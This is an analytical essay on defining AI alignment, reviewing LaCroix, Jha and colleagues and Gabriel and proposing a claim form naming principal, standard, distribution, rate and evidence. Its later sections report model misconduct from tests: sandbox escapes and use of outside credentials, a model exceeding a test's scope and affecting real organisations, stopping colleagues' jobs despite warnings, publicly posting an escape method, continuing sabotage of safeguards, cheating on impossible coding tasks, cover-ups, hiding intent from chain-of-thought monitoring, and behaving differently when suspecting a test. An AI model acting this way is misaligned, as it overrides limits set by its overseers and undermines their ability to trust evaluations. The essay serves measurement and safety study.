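LaCroix sorts the people involved into "shareholders", who create, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", who live with its effects. He doesn't think a developer can avoid choosing between them by aiming at the values of humanity. As a group grows, its members have fewer preferences in common, until only abstractions like justice and welfare are left, and these are too general to train a system on.

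It is difficult to call everyone on both lists a principal, because in economics a principal is somebody who delegates a task, and the residents of the over-patrolled neighbourhood never delegated anything to the software. *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup, 2026), a review of LaCroix's 2025 book, which uses the same three axes, makes this point with a harsher case. A child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, though she never used anything made from them. Nyrup agrees that this is a grave injustice but doubts that it is a problem of task delegation, since the child's complete exclusion from delegation is a core part of the wrong. Korinek and Balwit's concept of an externality fits her case better, because an externality is by definition a cost to someone who never agreed to it.

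### Is missing information a form of misalignment?

The information axis is the most unusual part of LaCroix's proposal. He writes that a system with a perfectly specified objective may "still fail to be aligned" because nobody can effectively monitor or verify its outputs.

Suppose two offices run identical copies of the file assistant, but only one office keeps a log of deletions. Both copies would respond to any request in the same way. On LaCroix's account, the office without a log has an alignment problem that the other doesn't have, and it could reduce the problem by switching on the log, without changing the assistant. Most people would instead say that the office without a log doesn't know whether its assistant is aligned, which doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant is misaligned.

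LaCroix supports his view with a claim about economics, that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a draft of a textbook that LaCroix cites, agree that conflicting goals aren't sufficient, because a principal who knew everything the agent knew could write a contract that controlled the agent perfectly. But they don't agree that conflicting goals are unnecessary, since they call conflicting objectives and decentralised information the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. When people share the same objective but know different things, economists use a separate "theory of teams", which is about coordination and leaves incentives out.

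Economists who write about AI keep this usage. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model the training of employees, children and AI systems. They describe a principal-agent problem as one in which the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, and full alignment in their model means that no difference remains.

LaCroix is right that an agent who shares the principal's goals can still do the wrong thing out of ignorance, as the assistant did when it unknowingly deleted the only copy of the accounts. In that case the agent lacked information, whereas in the office without a log the principal does. Giving the assistant more information would have saved the accounts, but giving the office manager more would only show afterwards that they were gone, unless the manager used it to change something.

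LaCroix takes three kinds of missing information from economics, and none of them transfers perfectly:

- **Moral hazard** arises when the principal can't see what the agent does. LaCroix applies the term to networks whose inner workings nobody can observe and which may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Adverse selection** arises when the principal doesn't know what the agent is like before delegating the task. His AI example is the "black box" model, whose developers can't explain its outputs and often can't vouch for its training data.
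- **Non-verifiability** arises in economics when principal and agent both know what happened but can't prove it to a court. LaCroix widens the term to include principals who can't check an AI's work for themselves.

Nyrup objects to the comparison because a human agent usually knows more about their own behaviour and abilities than the principal does, while an AI system may have no such knowledge. A manager who hides a bad investment knows about it. When the file assistant skips a confirmation, perhaps neither the company nor the assistant has any information about why.

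LaCroix's wording also varies. In his introduction, misalignment "emerges" whenever one of the two conditions holds, but in the definition itself a problem "can arise" whenever one does. The stronger version would make every large neural network misaligned, since nobody can fully trace how one produces its outputs, and the term would then be useless for distinguishing between them. The weaker version is much more plausible, but it only identifies where problems might occur. As Nyrup points out, the structural definition picks out a broad class of problems and doesn't directly define misalignment.

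The hardest case for the information axis is a model that has learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers call preventing this the "inner alignment" problem, and LaCroix places it on the information axis because people can't see what the model has learned. But if a new tool let the developers read the model's goals, they would no longer lack the information, and the model would still have the wrong goal. It therefore makes more sense to treat missing information as a cause of misalignment, and as a reason to doubt claims that a system is aligned, than as misalignment itself.

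Nyrup would keep only the objectives axis as an explication of value alignment, and treat the three axes together as a wider class of problems with delegation. This is closer to what people already mean by "alignment". But we would still need to name a principal, because an objective has to belong to someone.

### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost

Like Askell and colleagues, LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of degree that depends on the principal. He considers complete alignment with everyone incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. He therefore proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost, instead of whether it is aligned. A police chief might say that the patrol software is aligned enough with the force because it saves officers' time. Because the chief specifies the force, listeners can easily see that he has left out the residents and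 the burden that extra patrols place on them.

LaCroix argues that for complex objectives nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle, although the word "enough" suggests a measurement. Measuring the gap between a system's formal objective and the true one would require writing the true one down as a formula, and anyone who could do that would simply give the formula to the system. LaCroix would instead decide whether a system is aligned enough by weighing how bad each possible error would be and demanding more evidence where errors are worse, which philosophers of science discuss as inductive risk.

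This argument rules out an exact formula, but people can often recognise a bad result without one. A panel of residents and criminologists could review a hundred patrol decisions and judge which made anyone safer. Their judgments might be too slow and expensive to train software on, but could still show that one program is worse than another. The panel would need to say whose safety it was judging, so LaCroix's question "for whom?" would apply to the measurement too.

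LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. He contrasts general-purpose models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its task is precisely defined, and few people have a direct stake in it. He presents the prediction as a structural claim supported by examples, and he doesn't test it.

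Since no design can satisfy everybody, LaCroix regards alignment as a task for institutions. Regulators and liability law can constrain which objectives a developer may pursue, audits and incident reports can spread information, and public consultation can add principals. He considers the objection that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them, and that a system built by that procedure would be aligned. He answers that a fair procedure can reduce conflict over whose interests count, but the resulting system may still optimise a poor proxy, and nobody may be able to inspect it. This seems right, since a city could consult the public well about its patrol software and still train it on a poor proxy such as arrest records.

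### Two questions and three ideals

LaCroix's questions leave "the system" undefined, as if its meaning were obvious. Jha and colleagues start with that term in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They treat alignment as a relation between x and y, and require anyone who uses the word to say what x somebody is trying to align and what target properties, y, it must have.

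They find three common pairs of answers in the research literature, each of which they call an ideal:

| Ideal | What is being aligned? | With what? |
|---|---|---|
| **Task reliability** | Behaviour that people can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| **Social judiciousness** | AI systems in actual use | Some external moral or social standard |
| **Takeover avoidance** | Whatever a very advanced AI optimises for | Targets that don't lead it to take over |

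An office manager who tries out the file assistant on a list of deletion requests is testing task reliability. A trade union might object that managers use the assistant's records to spy on staff, which is a complaint about social judiciousness. The union's x is the software together with what managers do with it, and the software itself may work perfectly. A researcher who wonders whether a far more capable successor would resist being switched off is worried about takeover avoidance, and may learn very little from tests on today's assistant.

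Jha and colleagues count the InstructGPT paper as work on task reliability, although the paper described its problem as alignment with users. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work around 2016 on AI takeover, and think researchers in academia and industry later adopted it for other purposes.

Social judiciousness is the hardest of the three to apply. A system fails it by creating, perpetuating or worsening "undesirable societal trends", so whether it passes depends on its consequences. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that any standard based on consequences leaves the time horizon unclear. Mark's recommender might do no visible harm in its first year but a great deal by its fifth, and the definition doesn't specify when to judge it.

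### When one change helps and harms

Jha and colleagues argue that the three ideals sometimes compete, so a change can make a model more aligned in one sense and less aligned in another. Their main example is hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as facts. Researchers concerned with social judiciousness want less of it because it spreads misinformation. Those concerned with takeover may object to reducing it without countermeasures, because doing so makes the model more competent. A model that better understands its own situation may be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on a test.

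The disagreement comes from fears of different harms. A more capable system causes less harm through being bad at its task, but it can cause more harm if it is pursuing the wrong task.

The hallucination example is plausible but speculative. Jha and colleagues cite no measurement linking fewer hallucinations to more scheming, and they later list that connection as a question for future research. The connection probably also depends on how hallucinations are reduced. A developer could reduce false statements by training a model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, which needn't make it better at planning.

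A better example is the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. A developer may train a model to keep objectionable content out of this reasoning. But Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 report from OpenAI's researchers that such training can lead a model to hide its intent while the bad behaviour continues. The visible text is then closer to what the developer wanted, but the cause of the behaviour is harder to find.

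In Gao and Wolitzky's mathematical model, an agent follows its training in the situations the training covered and acts on its own preferences everywhere else, although training also shifts those preferences somewhat. The best training often "over-corrects", teaching the agent to go further than the principal wants. For example, the file company might train its assistant to ask for confirmation before every trivial deletion, so that it is more careful in cases the company never thought of. Someone who tested only the trained cases would find the assistant annoying and less reliable, even though its preferences had moved closer to the company's. The result depends on what the company knows about the assistant's possible biases. If any pattern of bias is possible, over-correction loses its advantage, and the company should teach the right action in each case.

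Getting a task right can also trade off against avoiding everything that could go wrong. "Do only what we want" and "don't do what we don't want" are logically equivalent, but people test them differently, because they can check a fixed task directly but can't list every possible failure. Jha and colleagues note that a model can improve on mathematics tests and still hallucinate more. They cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than GPT-4.5.

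### Qualified terms and clearer laws

The paper makes five recommendations to researchers:

- Keep goals for society separate from properties of models.
- Acknowledge differences of method, such as how much speculation about future systems is acceptable.
- State what is being aligned and with what, and have conferences set up separate tracks and pools of reviewers for the different ideals.
- Use qualified alignment terms.
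- Explain the differences to policymakers and the public.

Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, illustrates the first recommendation. Two researchers may both want to stop AI from gradually taking power away from people. One trains models to contradict users who hold false beliefs, so that the users don't lose touch with shared reality. The other worries that this lets the companies behind the models overrule what people think. They share a goal for society but want opposite properties in the model, so nobody can tell from the goal alone what either is building.

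The fourth recommendation comes closest to replacing bare "aligned". Researchers who worry about takeover can't yet experiment on a superhuman AI, so they study the apparent goals of present models as a proxy. Jha and colleagues suggest calling this "preference alignment". A system has preference alignment if it has states resembling preferences and those preferences are desirable by some normative standard. A critic can then dispute one step, such as whether the model has preferences at all, without having to reject the whole worry about takeover.

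The term makes x much clearer, but its definition still refers only to "some normative standard", without specifying whose standard or in which situations. Many engineers also already use "preference alignment" for training a model on people's preferences, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. A reader who sees the phrase without its definition could easily assume it refers to people's preferences, when the new usage refers to the AI's.

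Jha and colleagues illustrate their fifth recommendation with the European Union's AI Act, which mentions both "alignment with human intent" and the need for appropriate technical tools to evaluate models. They complain that the Act doesn't distinguish between the three ideals. Auditors who look for demographic bias need very different methods from auditors who test whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and a law that requires only alignment gives them no principled way to choose. The example is somewhat unfair to the Act, because Recital 110, where the phrase about human intent appears, also lists self-replication and harmful bias as separate risks. But the complaint would fully apply to a shorter law, or to a contract that required only that a supplier's model be "aligned".

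### Three objections

Jha and colleagues answer three objections in the paper, and nobody appears to have published a reply to it so far.

One objection is that the disputes are purely about values, or that a single broad concept of alignment covers all three ideals. They reply that no single ideal can include aims that conflict, and compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over". The comparison fails because nothing can be both colours all over, whereas a system could be reliable, good for society and uninterested in power. Only some of the methods for achieving these ideals conflict. A drug may help the heart and damage the liver, but doctors still weigh both effects under a single concept of health.

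Their answer to the other half of the objection is stronger. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. "Must" is slightly too strong, because someone could think a takeover quite possible and still believe that researchers should first help the people AI is harming today. But beliefs about the future clearly account for much of the dispute, as they did when Christiano and Dai compared their estimates.

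A milder objection is that the ideals conflict so rarely that researchers can ignore the conflicts. Jha and colleagues concede that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves several ideals. But they argue that even outside evaluations of models, which seem useful to everyone, can go wrong if an official orders a test for self-replication when the real concern is bias. That is a good reason to say which ideal one means, but it doesn't show that the ideals conflict, since the official could order both tests. They then ask the other side to prove that the ideals are generally compatible, but it is hard to see why only that side should have to prove its claim, since neither has counted the cases.

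The last objection is that claims about how researchers use a word need data, such as surveys or counts of papers. Jha and colleagues reply that somebody has to distinguish the concepts before anyone can count them. They discuss a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cite their own community. Citation data can show that the two communities are separate, but not whether their aims conflict.

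This is a fair reply about the order of work, and some of the counting has since begun. Dönmez and Falenska found many underspecified aims, as well as recurring gaps between what researchers align, for whom, by what methods and on what moral grounds. They recommend that every project specify the desired behaviour, the normative concept behind it, the method, and the theory that justifies these choices. Their review supports the claim that researchers who use the word "aligned" leave unclear what is being aligned and to what. It doesn't test the bolder claim that improving a model by one ideal makes it worse by another, because testing that requires experiments on models.

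### The same patrol software in both papers

Jha and colleagues also mention predictive policing as a harm from incompetence, in which models pick up shallow or biased associations from their training data, or developers give them tasks that are practically impossible. But whether the software is incompetent depends on the task. A program that predicted next month's arrests perfectly would be very good at the task its developers trained it for, and it would keep sending patrols to the same streets. It would be a success if judged by its measurable behaviour alone, but it could be a disaster if judged together with the officers who follow its advice.

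The two questions about x and y show that difference well, but people can answer both without mentioning the residents, because "some external normative standard" could be the residents' or the police chief's. LaCroix's "for whom?" makes it much harder to leave the residents out. However, an engineer who hears only that the software is misaligned with the residents doesn't know whether to change the data, the model or the instructions to officers.

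In the formula Aligned(system, principal, standard, distribution), LaCroix's proposal is mostly about the principal. Jha and colleagues show that "system", which looked like the simplest term, can mean at least three different things, and they ask for some statement of the standard. Neither paper asks for the distribution, though LaCroix mentions unfamiliar inputs as a source of missing information, and Jha and colleagues write of "realistic settings" without saying which ones. A police force could therefore answer every question in both papers about its software and still not know whether the answers would hold in another city.

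## A claim form that names principal, standard and distribution

A police force that wants to know whether its patrol software would work as well in another city needs some details that LaCroix and Jha and colleagues mostly leave out. It needs to know in which situations someone has tried the software, how often it did what it should, and how anyone found out. Adding these to the system, the principal and the standard gives a claim with six parts:

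> System S meets standard T for principal P across distribution D at rate r, on evidence E.

For the file assistant, the claim could read: "Version 3 of the assistant follows the company's written deletion rules in ordinary office use 97 per cent of the time, as measured on 1,000 test requests from the company's engineers." The sentence is clumsy, but a sceptic would know which tests to repeat.

The form is a reconstruction, because each of the main proposals so far covers only some of its parts:

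| | Principal | Standard | Distribution | Rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Christiano** | The operator, H | What H wants | No | No | No |
| **Kierans and colleagues** | A group | Each member's own goals | A problem area, without frequencies | A score from 0 to 1 | No |
| **Varshney and colleagues** | Only the size of the audience | Knowledge, skills or behaviours | Everywhere, or certain settings | No | No |
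| **LaCroix** | "For whom?" | The principal's true objective | No | "Enough" | More where errors are worse |
| **Jha and colleagues** | No | "With what?" | No | No | No |

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper contains material for all six parts, but it is scattered through the paper and describes one model.

Companies' safety arguments are stronger on evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment of misalignment in high-stakes settings with eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that isn't confined to particular contexts is very unlikely. Its four supporting sub-claims include one about experience with earlier models and one about the training process. A separate claim covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and others distinguish use inside the company from use by outsiders. The claims cover evidence and distribution well, but their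 headings express likelihood in words like "somewhat unlikely". They also don't name a principal, but this hardly matters because almost nobody wants a catastrophe.

*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026) uses "alignment" for a different relation, between people and AIs who work together. Its three levels are whether they understand each other, whether they agree about moving forward, and whether they favour the same route. These levels cover the participants and their shared context but don't include a standard for the result. Li and colleagues point out that a highly aligned team may settle too early on a mediocre solution.

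### Six standards, and a seventh

The standard has the most published alternatives. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six, mainly for the simple case of one person and one AI. They can require different things of the file assistant:

| Standard | The AI does what... | What the file assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | the person tells it to do | Delete every folder with "old" in its name, including "Old Street office" |
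| **Expressed intentions** | the person means it to do | Delete only the out-of-date backups |
| **Revealed preferences** | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Keep the photo backups, because the user has often restored photos |
| **Informed preferences** | the person would want if rational and informed | Keep the accounts, because the user doesn't know this is the only copy |
| **Interests** | is objectively best for the person | Keep the accounts even if the user knows this and is just tired of looking at debts |
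| **Values** | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Keep the accounts even if deleting them would help the user get away with theft |

Gabriel finds problems with all of them. Literal obedience can go wrong, as when King Midas's wish turned his food to gold. An AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* circled to collect points and never finished the race. Following intentions is better, but intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and a very fast AI may face choices about which nobody has formed an intention.

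Revealed preferences seem more scientific because anyone can observe behaviour. But working back from behaviour to preferences requires a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in AI research, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that someone makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is how much they can expect to value the result. If β is 0, they choose at random. The larger β is, the more consistently they choose the option with the highest E[U(c)].

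Suppose a user keeps an old backup 73 per cent of the time and deletes it otherwise. The formula fits if β is 1 and the user values keeping a backup 1 unit more than deleting it. It fits equally well if β is 0.1 and the difference is 10 units, which would describe someone who cares a great deal but is careless. It also fits if β is −1 and the user values deleting 1 unit more, which would describe someone who tends to pick what they like less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such perverse ones. An AI therefore has to assume something about human rationality before it can learn what anyone prefers.

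Gabriel adds that observed choices are a poor guide to what people would want in an emergency, because people rarely face one. People also choose things that harm them, want to control or hurt others, and lower their expectations after years of deprivation. Informed preferences remove mistakes that come from ignorance, but a fully informed person can still have cruel aims. Most people agree on some core interests, like health and security, but stealing can also be in someone's interest.

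The remaining standard is values, but Gabriel says that in practice an AI would have to follow somebody's beliefs about value, so this standard includes its own principal. The main advantage of using values is that they can combine other standards. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm others. Similarly, the file assistant could follow its user's instructions unless they would destroy a colleague's work.

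Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role rather than with people's preferences. They argue that preferences change, vary with context, and may involve values that people can't rank on a single scale. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. All the relevant stakeholders would negotiate these norms.

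This standard suits the file assistant well. A good office assistant doesn't destroy the only copy of anything without checking, whoever gives the order. The user and the company could both accept that norm without first settling which of them is in charge. But "for principal P" becomes ambiguous, because the person the assistant helps may be only one of many people who agreed on its norms. A claim that uses this standard should specify who those people were. Otherwise a police force could negotiate the norms for its patrol software with officers and the mayor, and decide that residents weren't relevant stakeholders.

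Changing the standard can also change the rate, even if the principal and distribution stay the same. Of 1,000 deletions, 990 might follow the wording of the user's request, 970 might do what the user meant, and 940 might be in the user's interests. A company that called its assistant "99 per cent aligned" without naming the standard would be reporting the highest of three accurate figures.

### What a 97 per cent pass rate doesn't guarantee

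Suppose the file assistant follows the company's rules in 97 per cent of 1,000 test scenarios and fails in the other 30. If 50 scenarios involve urgent messages, all 30 failures may be among those 50. In that case, the assistant passes only 40 per cent of the urgent scenarios and all of the others. In a department where half the messages are urgent, it would pass about 70 per cent of the time. More generally, if a test contains f failures, the pass rate on a subset of m scenarios can be as low as 1 − f/m, or 0 if m is no larger than f.

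Overall results for real models can hide differences too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was broadly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 5, on standard safety evaluations. But in multi-turn conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A buyer worried about stalkers would care much more about the separate results.

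High pass rates for two principals separately also don't guarantee an equally high rate for both together. Suppose the assistant satisfies the user in 97 per cent of scenarios and the company in 97 per cent of the same scenarios. It satisfies both in 97 per cent if its failures always coincide, but in only 94 per cent if they never do, because it then fails one or the other in 6 per cent. For any two pass rates a and b, the guaranteed rate for both is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. With ten principals at 97 per cent each, the guaranteed rate for all of them is 70 per cent, and with 34 it is zero.

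The guarantee matters most when principals disagree, because the assistant is then less likely to fail both at once. For example, an assistant that skips the confirmation pleases the user but fails the company. If the company measured the two rates on different scenarios, even the 94 per cent figure doesn't follow.

A pass rate per request is also easy to mistake for a pass rate per day. If an assistant gets 97 per cent of requests right and its failures are independent, someone who makes 20 requests a day will have no failures on only about 54 per cent of days (0.97^20).

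A perfect test score doesn't rule out failures. If the assistant passes all 1,000 scenarios, and they are a random sample of its real work, its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 (by the rule of three, which holds with about 95 per cent confidence). At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures. Test scenarios are also rarely a random sample, because testers tend to write difficult ones on purpose.

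The reported failure rate also depends on how well the tester detects failures. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated monitor that looks for models cheating on tests. The institute checked the monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because some cheating may still be missed. If a monitor catches four fifths of failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 3 per cent means a true rate of 3.75 per cent. The claim form must therefore include E as well as r.

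### Filling in the form for Claude Mythos 5.2

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested whether the model would stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox so that the model could get out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

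| Part of the claim | Value |
|---|---|
| **System** | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| **Standard** | Don't use credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
| **Principal** | Whoever set the sandbox's limits, in this case Anthropic |
| **Distribution** | Anthropic's test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox |
| **Rate** | 96.9 per cent |
| **Evidence** | Anthropic's own tests |

The principal in this table is inferred from the standard. The system also needs to be specified carefully, because a product can include more than one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model, but Fable, the version for the general public, has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards block a request, as Pogorelec describes, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus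 5 for biology). Someone who uses Fable 5.2 may therefore encounter three models and the safeguards, and a test of Mythos 5.2 covers only part of that system.

The drop from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent is too large to ignore. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 per cent, however, and it would be a mistake to rank Mythos 5.2 above it without a much larger test. Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish 3.1 from 3.3 per cent reliably.

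The 39 per cent figure is also not the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards for Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11 to 35 per cent.

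The institute and Anthropic tested Mythos 5 against different standards and in different scenarios, and the failures in the institute's test reached people outside it. The lower figure in the institute's test, 21 against Anthropic's 39, therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 behaved better there. Mythos 5 has at least two rates of going out of bounds, and neither is more correct than the other.

A short report can easily leave out the distribution. In the summary of *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) writes that the model was less inclined to escape "in controlled tests", but the headline omits that condition.

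### When the model suspects a test

A tester can describe a distribution of scenarios in great detail and still overlook whether the model thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and passes all 960. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. It could fail all 40 and still have an overall pass rate of 96 per cent. Even if it passed them all, its true failure rate in such situations could be as high as 7 per cent. Ordinary requests from users may resemble the 40 much more than the 960.

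Models may also be most likely to suspect they are being tested in the tests that matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and in those about working with a lot of autonomy. The institute concludes that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

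However, a model that considers the possibility of a test may behave just as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for an effect. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

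This is more worrying than suspicion alone because it concerns the model's choices. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or it might break a rule because it thinks the situation is a game and nobody can get hurt. The 3.1 per cent could therefore be too low or too high as a guide to real use.

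In its published constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. If testers could show that Mythos 5.2 does this, its suspicions would hardly matter. They could report separate rates for scenarios in which the model did and did not suspect a test. But if it suspected a test 96 per cent of the time, they would need about 25,000 scenarios to get 1,000 without suspicion. The two groups would also differ in other ways, since the scenarios that arouse no suspicion are probably more realistic.

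### Which conditions to leave out

If a claim must name its principal, standard and distribution, it is unclear what else it must include. The model's version, the language of the request, the length of the conversation and the date could all matter. The terms used can also be ambiguous. "Ordinary office use" might mean use in a law firm in Leeds or a warehouse in Lagos. A claim that included every condition would be as long as the test log, which is too long to repeat easily.

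One way to limit the qualifications in a claim is to name a principal, standard or condition only when plausible alternatives would change the verdict. An AI that wants only paperclips fails every human principal, so the claim doesn't need to name one. In a one-person business, the user and the company are the same, so a claim about the file assistant doesn't need to specify which is the principal. Anthropic sells an optional fast mode that makes Mythos 5.2 generate text up to 2.5 times faster. There is no obvious reason for speed to affect whether the model leaves its sandbox, so a claim about that behavior can omit speed unless someone finds a reason to include it.

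The claim should also state which safeguards were in place. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A filter that blocks such requests could turn many of those failures into passes.

The rule works well in these cases, but it depends on a pass mark. If a buyer accepts an out-of-bounds rate of up to 5 per cent, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 pass and Mythos 5 fails. If the limit is 3.2 per cent, Opus 5.5 fails too. A developer who chooses the limit after seeing the results can therefore also choose which conditions seem to matter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint that the numbers in Anthropic's tests for biological threats went up without crossing the next threshold, and asks what kind of higher number would have crossed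 it.

"Plausible" also has to mean plausible to the audience. The file company's customers in Cardiff have thought of making requests in Welsh, even if the company never has.

Conditions can also combine, which is a harder problem. Suppose the assistant fails 2 per cent of the time when a message is urgent, 2 per cent of the time when a file is on a shared drive, and 40 per cent of the time when both are true. Someone who varied one condition at a time, starting from a calm message about a private file, would leave both out of the claim. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so nobody is likely to test them all thoroughly. The rule keeps the claim short, but the speaker may still miss conditions that matter.

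It also doesn't cover cases where nobody knows whether a condition changes the verdict, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In those cases, it makes sense to mention the condition and admit that its effect is unknown. The claim about Mythos 5.2 would then be: "In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which the model may have recognised as tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 stayed within bounds in 96.9 per cent of scenarios." The claim doesn't name a principal separately because the principal is whoever set the bounds.

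## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim to be the best-aligned model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.) Anthropic kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and offered it only to partners who maintain important software. The card praises the model's alignment in three places, each time in different words:

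- **Introduction:** by "essentially all available measures", it is "the best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date".
- **Start of the alignment chapter:** it is "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". The same sentence restricts this to "essentially every dimension we can measure".
- **End of the key findings:** it is "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior".

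The first two versions limit the claim to things Anthropic can measure, and "essentially" allows for exceptions. The third covers only average behaviour, which roughly specifies a distribution. None gives a rate or names a principal. The superlatives also compare the model only with Anthropic's other models, so they don't establish that it is aligned enough for any particular use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) later argued similarly that the company could be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

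The nearest thing to a standard is Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to the card, the model closely follows the constitution's goals in typical conversations. But the assessment covers several kinds of behaviour that serve different people. A model protects third parties at the user's expense when it refuses to help a criminal, serves the user when it doesn't flatter them, and serves Anthropic when it leaves Anthropic's safeguards alone. A model that improves in all three ways has become better aligned with three principals on three subjects, so it is easy to call it "better aligned" without saying with whom.

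Two sentences after the second version, Anthropic adds that Mythos Preview probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released". It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to much more dangerous places. For example, suppose a new model does harm half as often per task as the old one, but people give it ten times as many tasks without supervision and each failure does twice the damage. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 10 × 2 = 10 times as great.

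### The evidence in the card

For the assessment, experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands more for particular tests. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the new model didn't refuse harmless requests more often. Deception-related behaviours also fell by more than half.

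Other results were less impressive, and only the word "essentially" in the claim allows for them. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Mythos Preview cheated only slightly less than earlier models. When external testers gave it a transcript in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Early versions also acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when Andon Labs, another outside group, told them to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting.

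The worst incidents happened while Anthropic's staff were using or testing early versions. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful. When a simulated user told it to escape from a sandbox and message a researcher, it did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions.

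Anthropic also reports that its automated monitoring found the model trying to get round restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of completions within the company, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. It warns that cover-ups may be more common in other settings. These statements specify a behaviour, a rate, a distribution and a source of evidence, so they are much closer to an indexed claim than the headline claim is.

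The most important qualifier is "we can measure", because some of the worst behaviour occurred where Anthropic's measurements were weakest. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the first version widely, but the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later use. This was partly because the automated tests do not imitate very long working sessions well.

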